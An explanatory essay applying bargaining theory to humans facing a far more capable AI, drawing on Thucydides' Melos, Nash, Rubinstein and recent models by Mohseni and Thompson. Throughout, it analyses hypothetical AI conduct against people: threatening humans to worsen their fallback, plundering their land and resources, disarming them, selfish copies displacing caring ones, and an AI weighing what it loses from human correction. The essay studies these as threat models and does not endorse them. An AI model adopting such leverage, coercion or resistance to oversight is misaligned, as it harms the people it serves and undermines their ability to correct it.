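# How Humans Could Bargain with a Far More Capable AI

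## What bargaining means when one side is much stronger

Bargaining theory studies how parties who could all gain from an agreement settle on one out of many possible agreements. Economists use it to explain wages and prices, and political scientists use it to explain treaties and wars. More recently, philosophers and AI researchers have applied it to humans and AI, anticipating an AI far more capable than any person or government at planning, predicting and acting. Such an AI might care enough about what is good for humans that nobody would need to bargain with it. If it didn't, humans would have to negotiate with a party they could neither outwit nor overpower.

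The best-known case for despair about bargaining from weakness comes from 416 BC. Athens, then in a long war with Sparta, sent 38 ships and about 3,000 soldiers to the small island of Melos, a Spartan colony that had tried to stay neutral. Thucydides sets out the talks like the script of a play in *The Melian-Athenian Dialogue*. The Athenians wanted Melos to join their empire and pay tribute, and they refused to hear arguments about justice. They told the islanders that "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must", in Richard Crawley's translation of Thucydides' *The History of the Peloponnesian War*.

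The Melians then argued as a weak party should, by trying to show that Athens would lose something if it attacked. They said that other neutral states would turn against Athens, that Sparta would come to the rescue, and that Athens might itself fall one day and want mercy. The Athenian envoys answered each point and added that all of this lay in the future, while their force was already on the island. Melos refused the terms, and no Spartan army came. The town surrendered after a siege that ran into the winter. The Athenians killed the men of military age, sold the women and children as slaves, and later sent 500 settlers to live there.

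A stronger party may have a reason not to take everything. At Melos, the Athenians told the islanders that they would rather spare the town because they could profit from it if it survived. A siege costs money, and a surviving town pays tribute every year. So Melos had some leverage, meaning that Athens would be worse off if Melos refused every deal. But that leverage was small, so Athens offered little.

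### Bargaining without talks

Two sides can bargain without meeting to talk, as the Melians and the Athenians did. *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), in which the mathematician John Nash founded the modern theory, defines a bargaining situation as one in which two individuals can "collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way". The definition doesn't require offers or even speech. Suppose an AI leaves a town's water supply alone because the residents maintain the AI's substations, and the residents keep maintaining them because the AI leaves the water alone. The two sides have struck a bargain, though nobody proposed it. This is usually called tacit bargaining.

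The philosopher Aydin Mohseni takes the same broad view in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), which treats two parties as being in a bargaining situation whenever what one does affects the other. Disagreement is whatever happens once they stop cooperating, which need not be war. The approach assumes only that an AI acts as if it pursued goals and that those goals could differ from human ones, so it does not depend on any view about the inner life of machines.

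Nash simplified bargaining by assuming that both sides are highly rational, that each knows exactly what the other wants, that they have equal bargaining skill, and that neither can affect the other's welfare without the other's consent. A far more capable AI would put nearly all of these assumptions in doubt. The reasons differ from one assumption to another because "capable" can refer to at least four advantages.

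An AI may predict humans better than they can predict it. If it knows the worst terms they would accept, and they can only guess at the worst it would accept, it can offer them slightly better than their minimum and wait. It may also be better at building, seizing, protecting or destroying things, which changes what each side would have without an agreement. It may be more patient or quicker, so that delay hurts it less. And it may not need humans if it can run the power stations and chip factories by itself, so an agreement would add little to what it already has.

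These advantages don't always occur together. A system might forecast the behaviour of voters and ministers very well while running on rented servers that the owner can switch off. A fleet of robots might hold a territory while understanding little about the people living there. Becoming excellent at reading people would not necessarily free an AI from needing them, and these two changes would have quite different effects on the terms humans could expect.

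### Dividing the gains

Suppose humans and an AI can together produce 100 units of something both want. If they do not agree, the AI gets 60 and humans get 10. This pair of payoffs is the disagreement point. The surplus is what agreement adds to the total, here 100 − 70 = 30.

Nash's solution is the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. If *a* is the AI's share and *h* is the human share, with *a* + *h* = 100, that product is (*a* − 60)(*h* − 10). It peaks at 225, when each side gains 15, so the AI gets 75 and humans get 25. Giving the AI 80 or 70 instead lowers the product to 200. Humans receive half of the surplus but only a quarter of the total, because the AI would get 60 even without a deal.

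Why the product? Nash did not assume it. He laid down conditions that any reasonable solution should meet and proved that only this one meets them:

- The parties do not settle on an agreement if another one would be better for both.
- If they would choose some agreement from a large set of possibilities, they would still choose it after losing some of the others.
- If the situation looks the same from both sides, they gain equally.

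A further condition sits in the way he measures utility. The units are arbitrary, so a change of units cannot change the agreement.

The proof starts by rescaling both utilities so that the point with the largest product of gains is (1, 1). No available point can then have gains adding up to more than 2, because some mixture of that point and (1, 1) would have a product above 1. The whole set of possible agreements therefore fits inside a symmetrical square with (1, 1) on its edge. If the parties could choose anything in the square, efficiency and symmetry would lead them to (1, 1). That point is still available when the choice is limited to the possible agreements, so they choose it there too.

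Equal gains depend on having something like money that can pass freely between the parties. In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack swap small goods such as a book, a ball and a pen, and the solution leaves Bill 12 better off and Jack only 5. With money, each would gain 9. An AI and humans may want such different things that nothing could serve as money between them, and their gains could then be unequal too.

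The point about units implies that a more capable AI need not get a larger share. If the AI could do a thousand times as much with every unit it holds, its payoffs with and without an agreement would both rise a thousandfold, and the split would stay at 75 and 25. Mohseni finds something similar in a fuller model, which also tracks how far the AI can produce without humans. In that model, whether a trade can benefit both sides doesn't depend directly on the AI's capability. Capability still matters indirectly, through how independent the AI is, how much each side would lose in a conflict, and how much bargaining power the AI has.

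Bargaining power in that last sense covers whatever the disagreement point misses, such as patience, speed and the ability to commit. Economists represent it with a weight. If the AI's weight is 0.9, it takes nine tenths of the surplus, which leaves the AI with 87 and humans with 13. As the weight approaches 1, the human share approaches 10. It does not fall below 10, because humans can get that much without an agreement. When the AI is much stronger, the human share therefore depends mainly on how high that minimum is and whether the AI can lower it.

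### Threats, and the world before the AI

Nash's 1950 model assumes that neither side can hurt the other without its consent. Under that assumption, Athens could have refused to trade with Melos but could not have used its fleet against the island. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) extended the theory to cases where threats play a role. Each side first chooses what it will do if there is no agreement, and the two then divide the gains from agreement, measured against the outcome those choices would produce.

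Suppose the AI can ensure that, without an agreement, humans get 0 instead of 10, while it still gets 60. The surplus is now 40, and splitting it equally gives the AI 80 and humans 20. The AI has taken 5 units from humans without destroying anything or carrying out its threat.

If the two sides have equal bargaining skill and 100 units to divide, the AI gets 50 plus half the difference between its disagreement payoff and the humans'. A threat therefore improves a side's share whenever carrying it out would hurt the other side more than the side making it. With disagreement payoffs of 60 for the AI and 10 for humans, the AI gets 75. If it could reduce the humans' disagreement payoff to 0 by lowering its own by 5, its share would rise to 77.5. Humans can gain from threats in the same way. If they could cut the AI's disagreement payoff from 60 to 40 while lowering their own by 5, the AI would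 get 67.5 and humans 32.5.

A threat is hard to believe if carrying it out would leave the party that made it worse off. Once talks have failed, that party has nothing left to gain by keeping its word, and the other side knows this. Nash's model assumes that both parties are bound to carry out their threats. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) finds that enforcement is much less of a problem when the two sides deal with each other indefinitely and can sign contracts along the way. Enforcement is harder in a single confrontation, where the outcome depends on whether a party can commit beforehand to carrying out its threat. An AI that can push humans down to 0 without making itself worse off does not face this difficulty.

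Now suppose that humans had 30 before the AI existed. A split of 75 and 25 or of 80 and 20 would leave them worse off than they were, but they would be right to accept either, since 25 beats 10 and 20 beats 0. Both deals are also efficient and peaceful. Mohseni builds an argument on this gap between the disagreement point and what could be called the pre-AI baseline, meaning how well off humans were before. Bargaining theory does not connect the two. The same gap existed at Melos, which by its own account had been independent for 700 years when Athens offered it a choice between tribute and destruction. Paying tribute would have been better than the destruction that followed, but worse than the independence the Melians already had.

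| Situation | AI without agreement | Humans without agreement | Surplus | AI's share | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI leaves human resources alone | 60 | 30 | 10 | 65 | 35 |
| Humans lose ground if talks fail | 60 | 10 | 30 | 75 | 25 |
| AI can push humans to nothing | 60 | 0 | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| Humans can damage the AI's fallback | 40 | 5 | 55 | 67.5 | 32.5 |
| AI gains nothing from humans | 90 | 10 | 0 | 90 | 10 |

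In the top three rows, the surplus grows as humans do worse. The large gains people cite from cooperating with AI sometimes reflect how badly humans would do without that cooperation.

Humans could end up below the baseline even without a war. Mohseni considers the objection that an AI with no need of humans could just leave them in peace, and accepts it if the AI can get what it wants without touching anything humans have. In that case, shown in the top row, humans end up above the baseline. But an AI with open-ended goals would also want land, energy and materials, and it could outbid humans for them. In the example, humans end up with at least their original 30 only if failed talks would leave them with at least 20, which is a third less than they had.

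### Patience and speed

Nash's theory leaves out the haggling. Rubinstein (1982) modeled it in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*. Two players have to divide a pie. One proposes a division and the other accepts or refuses. After a refusal, a period passes and the player who refused makes the next proposal. They alternate until one accepts. Delay hurts both players because each values a slice tomorrow less than the same slice today. A discount factor of 0.9 means that a slice loses a tenth of its value with each period of waiting.

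Neither player will offer more than it must. Call the players 1 and 2, with discount factors δ₁ and δ₂, and let *x* be the share player 1 keeps when proposing and *y* the share player 2 keeps when proposing. Player 2 will accept an offer as long as it is worth at least as much as waiting one period and keeping *y*, so player 1 offers exactly δ₂*y*. By the same reasoning player 2 offers δ₁*x*. This gives two equations, 1 − *x* = δ₂*y* and 1 − *y* = δ₁*x*, and solving them gives the first proposer's share:

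*x* = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

If both discount factors are 0.9, the proposer gets 0.1/0.19, or about 53 percent. If an AI with a discount factor of 0.99 makes the first offer to humans with 0.9, it gets 0.1/0.109, or about 92 percent. The AI would still get about 91 percent if humans made the first offer, so going first matters little. The players can work all this out in advance, so the first offer is accepted at once. If they split the earlier surplus of 30 this way, the AI ends up with about 87.5 in total and humans with 12.5.

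A similar calculation applies to speed. Suppose both sides are equally patient, but the AI needs one day to prepare a counteroffer and a human negotiating team needs ten. Each refusal by the humans then delays the talks by ten days, while each refusal by the AI delays them by one. If a day's delay matters only slightly, the AI gets roughly ten elevenths of the surplus. Giving human negotiators the authority to answer quickly could help them as much as making them more patient, and is probably easier.

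The 92 percent figure depends a lot on how delay hurts the players. Rubinstein also considers the case where each player loses a fixed amount for every period of haggling instead of a fraction of the pie. In that case, the first proposer takes everything if their loss per period is even slightly smaller than the other player's. It is hard to believe that a real negotiation would depend on a difference that small. People in the laboratory do not follow the model closely either. In *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, where the players had unequal discount factors, learning and fairness mattered as well as rationality, and the fitted model had to allow for a bias toward refusing unequal offers.

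The economist Rasmusen reaches a gentler result by assuming instead that a tough stance raises the chance that talks break down. The side with the bigger share loses more from a breakdown and so has less reason to be tough, which brings the two sides back to an even split. This argument has some merit for humans bargaining with an AI. If the AI had 87.5 and humans had 12.5, the AI would lose 27.5 in a breakdown and humans only 2.5.

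It is also far from certain that an AI would be the more patient side, because intelligence and patience are separate traits. A system that does not age and can store copies of itself may be able to wait for decades, but a system whose developer plans to replace it soon may be in more of a hurry than the humans it is bargaining with.

### Options that change nothing

People who feel weak in a negotiation are often advised to find an alternative. The advice is sound but has a catch. Under what economists call the outside option principle, what each side gets while the argument drags on determines the split, and what a side could get by walking out for good only sets a floor on its share. Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky worked this out in 1986 in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, which showed how the haggling model and Nash's solution fit together.

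In the example that gave the AI 75 and humans 25, the 60 and the 10 can be read as what each side has while the stalemate lasts. If humans could leave the talks altogether and live in some other way worth 20 to them, that option would not raise their share above 25, even though 20 is twice what they have during the stalemate. The AI knows that they would not give up 25 to take 20, so it has no reason to improve its offer. If leaving were worth 28, the AI would have to give them 28, but no more. Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton tested this principle in a laboratory experiment published in 1989, and it predicted their subjects' agreements better than the rival idea that an outside option always raises one's share.

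So if humans could still return to life before the AI, worth 30 in the example, that option would protect them completely, and the agreement would move to 70 and 30. But a society that has let an AI run its farms, grids and hospitals for twenty years cannot quickly go back to the old arrangements. Once returning is worth less than 25, the option no longer affects the terms.

The principle applies to the AI as well. Suppose it could replace its human partners with machines and be left with 70 after paying for them. As long as that figure stays below the 75 the AI already gets, the human share doesn't change. If cheaper robots then raise the figure to 85, the human share falls to 15, and each further increase reduces it by the same amount. A long period of stable terms is therefore weak evidence that humans are still hard to replace. But if the AI could bring in the machines during the dispute,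 the 70 would be its disagreement payoff, not just what it could get by walking away, and the split would already be 80 for the AI and 20 for humans.

### Why weak states often do well

All these models take the payoffs as given, and the payoffs in the examples favour the AI. Diplomatic history gives some reason to think the weaker side's payoffs are often better than its size suggests. Snidal, Hale and colleagues (2024), in *The power of the “weak” and international organizations*, point out that only six countries have at least a tenth of the economic output of the United States. The others still send diplomats to Washington, which they would have little reason to do if total resources settled everything.

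Zartman and Rubin (2000) open *Power and Negotiation* by asking, "How can weaker parties negotiate with stronger parties and still get something?" Weak states do negotiate with strong ones, and often do rather well, even though a weak state that expects to lose should avoid the talks and a strong state that expects to win should not need them. Zartman (2008), in *Negotiation and Conflict Management*, calls this the Structuralists' Paradox, after the scholars who equate power with resources.

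When one side is much stronger, bargaining depends largely on the difference between aggregate power, which is everything a party has, and issue power, which is the part it can bring to bear on the matter under discussion. Zartman takes this distinction partly from Mark Habeeb's 1988 study of how weak nations bargain with strong ones. An aircraft carrier, for example, is of little use in an argument with an ally over fishing quotas. In *Small States, Great Power*, Long (2017) cites the political scientist David Baldwin, who argues that analysts get such cases wrong because they forget that a country "may be weak in one situation but strong in another". Large countries can also lack issue power. In *It's Not the Size, It's the Relationship*, Long (2017) observes that Bangladesh has about fifteen times as many people as Sweden, but that this may be no advantage when the subject is garment production,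 since Sweden is the home of H&M.

Zartman draws on ten case studies, including the United States' talks with Canada, Indonesia and Egypt, India's with Nepal, and the European Community's with tiny Andorra. The stronger side usually opened with a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If that failed, it moved to take-it-or-suffer, which in Nash's terms means lowering the other side's disagreement payoff. The weaker states all resisted. They stalled, walked out, appealed to outsiders and fought over details after the stronger side had set the framework. None completely reversed the imbalance, but most ended up with results that did not harm them and often helped. The unequal talks often went better than the equal ones. Mali and Burkina Faso, two poor and evenly matched neighbours, deadlocked over a border because each feared giving the other even a slight advantage.

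This evidence is encouraging but seriously limited. All ten cases are negotiations, so they exclude those where a strong state simply took what it wanted. The sample therefore leans toward situations in which the strong side already had some reason to deal. The gaps between the two sides are also modest compared with the gap between humans and a far more capable AI. Canada's officials, for example, could understand American trade law as well as the Americans did.

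Zartman gives three reasons why the stronger parties held back: the weak were clever at handling them, they were busy with other problems while the weak concentrated on one, and they valued the relationship. A far more capable AI would anticipate most clever tactics, and if it could run a separate copy for every negotiation, it would not be distracted either. The relationship is the remaining reason, but in Zartman's cases it restrained the stronger side only while that side still needed something from the weaker. With the Cold War over, Zartman expected the United States to lose patience with Egyptian and Indonesian tactics if it stopped caring about good relations with those countries. India sometimes took Nepal for granted, even while the two were negotiating over rivers that rise in Nepal, because it judged that the Himalayas made Nepal unlikely to turn to China.

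## What humans would have to withhold or threaten

Humans could make an AI worse off for refusing a deal by withholding something it needs, as strikers do, or by damaging something it has. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Salib and the philosopher Goldstein (2026) describe a "high-power" AI against which neither would work, because it needs nothing from humans and risks nothing by attacking them. They add that even a superintelligent AI could still need something from humans or risk something by attacking them. Mohseni and Henry Thompson have each recently used an economic model to try to work out how much need or risk would be enough to protect people. Mohseni reaches a pessimistic conclusion and Thompson a hopeful one, though they disagree about less than their conclusions suggest.

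### How much leverage is enough

Mohseni starts with one unit of resources, which can stand for all land, energy and materials. Humans get a share *x* and the AI gets the rest. The human payoff is 1 − *e*^(−*sx*), so each addition to their share helps, but less than the one before. The number *s* measures how productively humans can use resources. Before the AI, humans had all the resources and *s* was 1, which gives a baseline payoff of about 0.63. The AI's technology raises *s*, so people can live as well as before on less. The share that gives them the baseline payoff, called *x*ₕ, is 1/*s*.

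The AI turns each unit it keeps into κ units of whatever it wants, where κ is its capability. It can do this only if humans get enough to keep working and to maintain their institutions and infrastructure. Otherwise its output drops to a fraction θ of the full amount, where θ is its independence. At θ = 0 the AI produces nothing without humans, and at θ = 1 it produces as much without them as with them. The damage humans can do if talks fail is γ, expressed as a fraction of the most the AI could produce.

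Suppose the AI does not care about humans at all. An agreement that leaves them a share *x* gives it κ(1 − *x*). Without an agreement it has all the resources but only κθ of output, and it loses another κγ to whatever humans do to it. It prefers the agreement as long as *x* is below 1 − θ + γ. Humans can therefore stay at their old standard of living only if

*x*ₕ < 1 − θ + γ

In this model, 1 − θ is the value of withholding and γ is the value of threats. Capability cancels out, so it matters only indirectly.

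Suppose *s* = 5, so that humans need a share of 0.2, and suppose they would keep working for less. If θ is 0.9, withdrawing all human work reduces the AI's output by a tenth, so it will concede at most 0.1, half of what people need. If they can also destroy 15 percent of its potential output, the limit rises to 0.25 and a good enough deal becomes possible. Now suppose the AI becomes ten times as capable while humans can still do only the same absolute amount of damage. If that was 15 units out of 100, it is now 15 out of 1,000, so γ falls to 0.015. The limit drops to 0.115, and humans can no longer secure their old standard of living.

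This result depends heavily on the damage being a fixed amount. Wrecking one warehouse hurts a richer AI proportionally less, but cutting off a tenth of its electricity may hurt it at least as much in proportion, because an AI that does more with each unit of electricity also loses more with each unit. If the damage humans could do grew in proportion to the AI's capability, γ would stay at 0.15 and the deal would hold. It would also hold if the AI's technology doubled human productivity again, to *s* = 10, since people would then need only 0.1.

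When θ reaches 1, humans can still keep their baseline through threats if γ is larger than *x*ₕ, but the AI would then be better off if humans did not exist. It would always have a reason to look for a way to disarm them. Withholding work does not have this drawback, because an AI that needs human work has a reason to keep the workers.

The inequality shows only that a good enough deal exists, and humans might not get it. Mohseni finds that as the AI's bargaining power approaches its maximum, humans receive the larger of what they would have without a deal and the minimum that keeps them working. Suppose that minimum is a share of 0.05, worth a payoff of 0.22 when *s* is 5, and that people would lose half of their baseline payoff if talks failed, leaving them with 0.32. Because 0.32 is larger, that is all they get from a deal, even if the AI cannot produce anything without them.

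Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of its parameters. In about 62 percent of them, some deal would have left both sides better off than they would be without each other, but an uncaring AI would have agreed to one in only 37 percent. These percentages reflect the ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities, but they do show that many mutually beneficial deals can fail before humans become dispensable. In Mohseni's illustration of the transition, humans need a third of all resources. Trade could in principle protect them until θ reaches 0.67, but the AI's growing bargaining power ends that protection at about 0.34.

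### What the AI would have to care about

When θ is 1 and γ is 0, an AI that does not care about humans loses by leaving them anything. Mohseni gives the human payoff a weight of α in the AI's payoff, and the AI's other goal a weight of 1 − α. If the AI has all the bargaining power, humans reach their baseline only when α is above κ / (κ + *s*/*e*). With *s* = 5, this threshold is about 0.84 for a capability κ of 10, 0.98 for 100 and 0.998 for 1,000. It rises because a more capable AI can do more with a hectare of land, and so gives up more by leaving it to people.

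The individual numbers mean little because they depend on the units used to measure the two payoffs. The more important claim, that the required weight approaches 1, requires a premise Mohseni calls insatiable goals, meaning that as the AI becomes more capable, an extra unit of resources becomes increasingly valuable to it relative to its value to humans. If human productivity rose as fast as the AI's capability, the required weight would stay at 0.84. In the part of the parameter sweep where humans are weakest, the median required weight is 0.98 if the AI's goal grows with its capability and 0.51 if it does not.

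Besides insatiable goals, Mohseni assumes, without deriving it, that a more capable AI becomes more independent and gains bargaining power, that humans can do it proportionally less damage, and that humans lose more in a conflict. Each assumption is plausible but could fail. For example, some economists expect new kinds of human work to keep appearing as machines take over the old ones, in which case θ might never reach 1.

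Sufficient care for humans could also disappear over time. An AI that leaves 20 percent of its resources to humans accumulates resources more slowly than a copy that leaves nothing, so the selfish copies spread unless somebody penalises them. In Mohseni's model, the expected penalty has to be at least 20 percent of a selfish copy's resources to prevent this. If monitors catch half of the selfish copies and confiscate half the resources of each one they catch, the expected penalty is 25 percent and the selfish copies die out. If monitors catch only 30 percent of them, the expected penalty is 15 percent and the selfish copies take over.

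### Four reasons not to plunder

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Thompson (2025) starts from an AI at least as unfriendly as Mohseni's. It places no value on human welfare and wants to make paperclips, which requires zinc that humans own. Thompson asks when the AI would not simply take all the zinc, and weakens the human position step by step.

A government can still punish the AI with fines, limits on its electricity and computing, or the loss of its internet access. The AI gains more by stealing zinc than by buying it, unless it is punished for the theft. The threat of punishment therefore works only if the AI expects humans to carry it out. If humans lose 20 from a theft and would lose 5 by punishing it, they will punish it, and an AI that foresees this will buy its zinc. If they would lose 30 by punishing it, they will let the theft go, and an AI that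 foresees this will steal.

Thompson next assumes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, each controlling its own territory. People who have been robbed can move some of their production to a rival that steals less. Suppose plundering brings the AI 100 at once but only 10 in each later period, because much of the production has left, while a moderate levy brings in 40 every period. With a discount factor δ, plunder is worth 100 + 10δ/(1 − δ) and the levy is worth 40/(1 − δ). The levy is at least as good when 90δ ≥ 60, so the discount factor must be at least two thirds. In general, the later income that plunder destroys, discounted to the present, must be at least as large as the extra income that plunder brings today.

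If the rivals collude, or one AI dominates them all, people have nowhere to go. Thompson borrows from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a secure hold on a territory does better by taxing it than by looting it, because people who lose everything have no reason to produce much next year. The arithmetic and the two-thirds threshold are the same as before, but humans no longer have any move to make. The safety this offers is bleak, since Thompson notes that the same logic covers slavery, under which a patient AI would give its human property food, medical care and education to the extent that this raised output.

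In the last case the AI gets only one chance to take anything, so it has no future income to protect. Thompson adapts economist Peter Leeson's model of people who lived among bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule. Humans produce only what they need to live on, so robbing them is a waste of effort. An AI that wants zinc then has to pay for it before humans produce it. If trading is worth 50 to the AI and ignoring humans to work on something else is worth 20, it will pay in advance as long as it values later delivery at least 40 percent as much as delivery today.

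This last result is ingenious but fragile, because it needs an AI that can take anyone's goods but cannot force anyone to work, even though slavery was possible one step earlier. The model also doesn't cover what happens after delivery. Once the zinc exists, an AI that strong could take both it and the advance payment.

An AI's patience helps humans in Thompson's cases because it stops the AI from taking everything at once, whereas in Rubinstein's haggling model it got the AI most of the surplus. Thompson expects an AI with no natural lifespan to be very patient. But an AI that faced a 40 percent chance of being replaced each year, and cared only about what it could collect before then, would have a yearly discount factor of at most 0.6. With the payoffs above and a period of one year, it would plunder. Developers who replace their systems often, partly to stay in control, could be making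 plunder more likely.

### Whether the AI goes on wanting human output

In the two cases with repeated dealings, the AI doesn't plunder because its income would fall to 10 afterward. But it would then have the mines, the land and the power stations, and it might learn to use them. The table keeps Thompson's condition and the other payoffs the same, and varies only what the AI earns in each period after taking everything.

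| AI's income per period after plunder | Lowest discount factor at which it prefers the levy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 25 | 0.80 |
| 35 | 0.92 |
| 40 or more | none |

Once the AI can earn 40 a period without human cooperation, no amount of patience protects anyone. The left-hand column has much the same role as independence in Mohseni's model. Thompson assumes that the AI keeps wanting what humans make, while Mohseni assumes that it eventually stops, and neither model can show which assumption is right.

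Thompson and Mohseni also use different standards. Thompson asks whether people escape total plunder, while Mohseni asks whether they live as well as they did before the AI. People who hand over 40 every period and get nothing in return could pass Thompson's test and fail Mohseni's. The two models are compatible on rivalry between AIs. In Mohseni's model, AIs that compete for human partners bid up the human share, but never above 1 − θ. At θ = 0.9, competition can get people at most a tenth of all resources, and at θ = 1 it can get them nothing. Mohseni adds that copies of one AI model might bargain as a single party instead of competing.

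Thompson considers an AI that is self-sufficient and has no interest in human property. It would have little reason to steal, but it might still do great harm through side effects such as pollution. Thompson suggests that humans could pay it to stop, and that they would try harder to do so the greater the harm. But their willingness to pay would not help if the AI had no use for anything they own.

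### Comparative advantage and the draught horse

Thompson uses comparative advantage to explain why an AI that is better than people at everything would still want their work. This is the economists' principle that a producer should do what it is best at relative to the other things it could be doing. The economics writer Noah Smith makes the case at length in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). He imagines that a certain amount of computing can produce $1,000 of value by acting as a doctor for an hour, while a human doctor produces only $200. But the same computing could produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer, so using it as a doctor wastes $1,000, and the human keeps the job despite being five times worse at it.

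The argument works because computing is limited and human brains do not use any. Readers often object that computing will become very cheap. Smith replies that a richer world also finds more valuable uses for it, so using it for a dull task still means giving up a better use. This reply is correct, but it shows only that some human work can add to total output as long as computing has better uses elsewhere.

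It can add very little, though. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a forum essay, notes that the principle does not guarantee a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above subsistence. In the model of *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), even an AI with only average human competence and coordination can lower wages without reducing employment. Humans can stay cost-effective beside a more capable AI only if their pay reflects the cost of computing and their productivity relative to the AI, and still covers what they could get elsewhere. Comparative advantage implies that θ is below 1. For people to keep their old standard of living through trade alone, 1 − θ must exceed *x*ₕ, which is a much stronger requirement.

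The principle may not even decide who does a given task. Work usually comes in sequences, and *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) proves that the cheapest way to run a sequence can involve giving AI a step that a human would do more cheaply, however large the human's advantage at that step. Whether the step goes to AI depends on the steps before and after it. A clerk who is good at one check in the middle of an automated process may lose that work because the process is cheaper to run without stopping for a human.

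Horses are the usual counterexample. They remained relatively good at pulling things after motor vehicles arrived, yet the United States lost most of its horses and mules. Smith's explanation is that horses needed urban land for stables and people's time for their care, and both had become more profitable in other uses. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the same point about the European conquest of the Americas. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes his remark that the labour of Native Americans was not necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on.

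Smith's doctor could be in the same position. Suppose the land, food and electricity that support an hour of her work could instead run machines that produce $300. Comparative advantage determines which job she should do given that she is there, but not whether a party that could take her land would want her there at all. The principle describes what people gain by trading, and a strong enough AI could choose force instead.

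Smith accepts a version of this. If energy were the only limit on computing, it could make economic sense to starve people to run more AI. Smith thinks other limits will matter more, citing a rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years while energy prices have changed little. When Smith reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, the new introduction stressed that good jobs were only a possibility and recommended laws to stop data centres from using up the land and energy people need.

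Such laws might work very well, but people would be safe because a government could enforce a limit on the AI or its owners, not because of comparative advantage. Comparative advantage would mean there were jobs for people within that limit, but the limit would be gone if the AI could ignore the government. People would therefore still need leverage, although comparative advantage could affect how they used it.

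The comparison with horses has limits too. Unlike horses, humans can vote, strike and commit sabotage, and they start with nearly all the property and all the governments. But the situation of the remaining horses is not very reassuring. People now keep them largely for entertainment, according to the same forum essay, so in Mohseni's terms they depend on care.

### Less need, and less reason to harm

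A more hopeful reply is that an AI with no need of humans would have little reason to bother them. Barnett (2024), discussing *Consider granting AIs freedom*, grants that harming humans will get easier as they matter less to the economy, but argues that it will also become less important. Similarly, few people today have any reason to fight hunter-gatherers, who do not run governments or stand in anyone's way.

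This somewhat weakens the idea that an AI would attack out of fear. It even suggests that keeping threats in reserve is risky, because an AI has more reason to act against people who can do real damage than against harmless people. Mohseni recommends preserving the ability to make AI worse off, because it may be the last leverage humans have. Both points could be right, in which case a small threat might be the worst kind to have, because it would be enough to provoke an AI but too weak to deter it.

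The analogy is less reassuring about land, because hunter-gatherers lost much of theirs to farmers and settlers who wanted to use it. A commenter on Barnett's post worried that if AIs could profit from getting rid of humans, both sides might prefer a settlement to a fight, but the settlement would amount to extortion, and its terms would get worse as humans had less to offer. Barnett replied that even then, AIs would create so much new value that people would probably be no worse off than if AI had never existed, and that people could still hope for a comfortable retirement.

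Mohseni's model calls that step into question. New value raises the human share only if something makes the AI part with it. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) similarly finds that when unequal agents trade, the much more powerful ones bring no economic benefit to the rest in equilibrium. Mohseni accepts Barnett's view for cases where people care only about consumption and the AI's goals are bounded. If people also want to be able to correct the AI, it has to care about them to some degree. It has to care more the better their oversight works, because it then loses more by being corrected.

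An AI may not spare Earth just because it would give up little by doing so. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky calculates that an AI that had enclosed the sun would lose about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sun's energy by leaving Earth its sunlight. That is like asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion fortune, which he would not give. The comparison is a good reply to the claim that a small sacrifice is reason enough for an AI to make it. It applies less well to an AI that cares even a little about humans and has a goal that more sunlight would hardly advance. In practice, then, the disagreement with Barnett depends on how open-ended an AI's goals would be.

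### How much AI needs people in 2026

AI currently depends almost completely on people. Without people, power stations would stop, and nobody would replace broken chips or cooling pumps. To survive alone, AI systems would have to run robots that could maintain and eventually rebuild this infrastructure, including the factories that make the chips and the robots. In 2026 Salib and Goldstein still classed existing systems as "low-power", meaning that humans can reliably control them whatever their goals.

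Physical labour is the easiest part of this dependence to observe. In June, *AI data center boom hits a human bottleneck* (Killian, 2026) reported that a lack of skilled workers could slow data centre construction despite billions of dollars in funding. By September, the shortage was raising wages in the skilled trades and the cost of building homes, according to *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch* (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026). *Data center employers face acute shortage of skilled workers, report finds* (Kalser, 2026) reports that the staffing company Kelly Services was advising employers to recruit from telecommunications and the electricity grid.

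The electricians are bargaining with companies that want the data centres for their own reasons, so these wages don't measure human leverage over AI. Mohseni treats the people who control AI as the other party as long as it remains a tool. Companies can also replace one electrician with another, which weakens all of them unless they act together. And their work adds to the computing power that a later, more independent AI could use.

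AI's dependence on human thinking looks less secure. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that human advantage is increasingly limited to two shrinking areas, physical work and work whose results nobody can yet measure well. People keep some value as the final check on what AI produces, since unchecked mistakes can do serious damage. Their judgement also counts in situations where nobody knows the odds, but the paper calls this advantage "strictly provisional", because machines can take over such a task once someone finds a way to measure it. Such tasks would include much research. For some time, an AI could design its own successors with almost no human help but still depend completely on people to pour the concrete and run the chip factories.

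How long this will last is disputed. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposes as a milestone a population of AI systems that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. This fits the bargaining problem better than most definitions of advanced AI. Cotra considers it plausible within five to ten years, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it might never happen. In their debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, they argue about humanoid robots and tacit knowledge, the skills workers have but cannot fully write down.

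Humans would not immediately lose their leverage when AI reached that milestone. AI systems that could carry on alone at half their normal output (θ = 0.5) would still lose the other half if people stopped working. In the example where humans need a fifth of all resources, that leaves plenty of room for a deal. Leverage also depends on how long the dispute lasts. A strike by repair crews might cripple an AI within weeks but achieve little over ten years if the AI could keep going long enough to build their replacements. An AI that expected such a strike would have good reason to stockpile spare parts.

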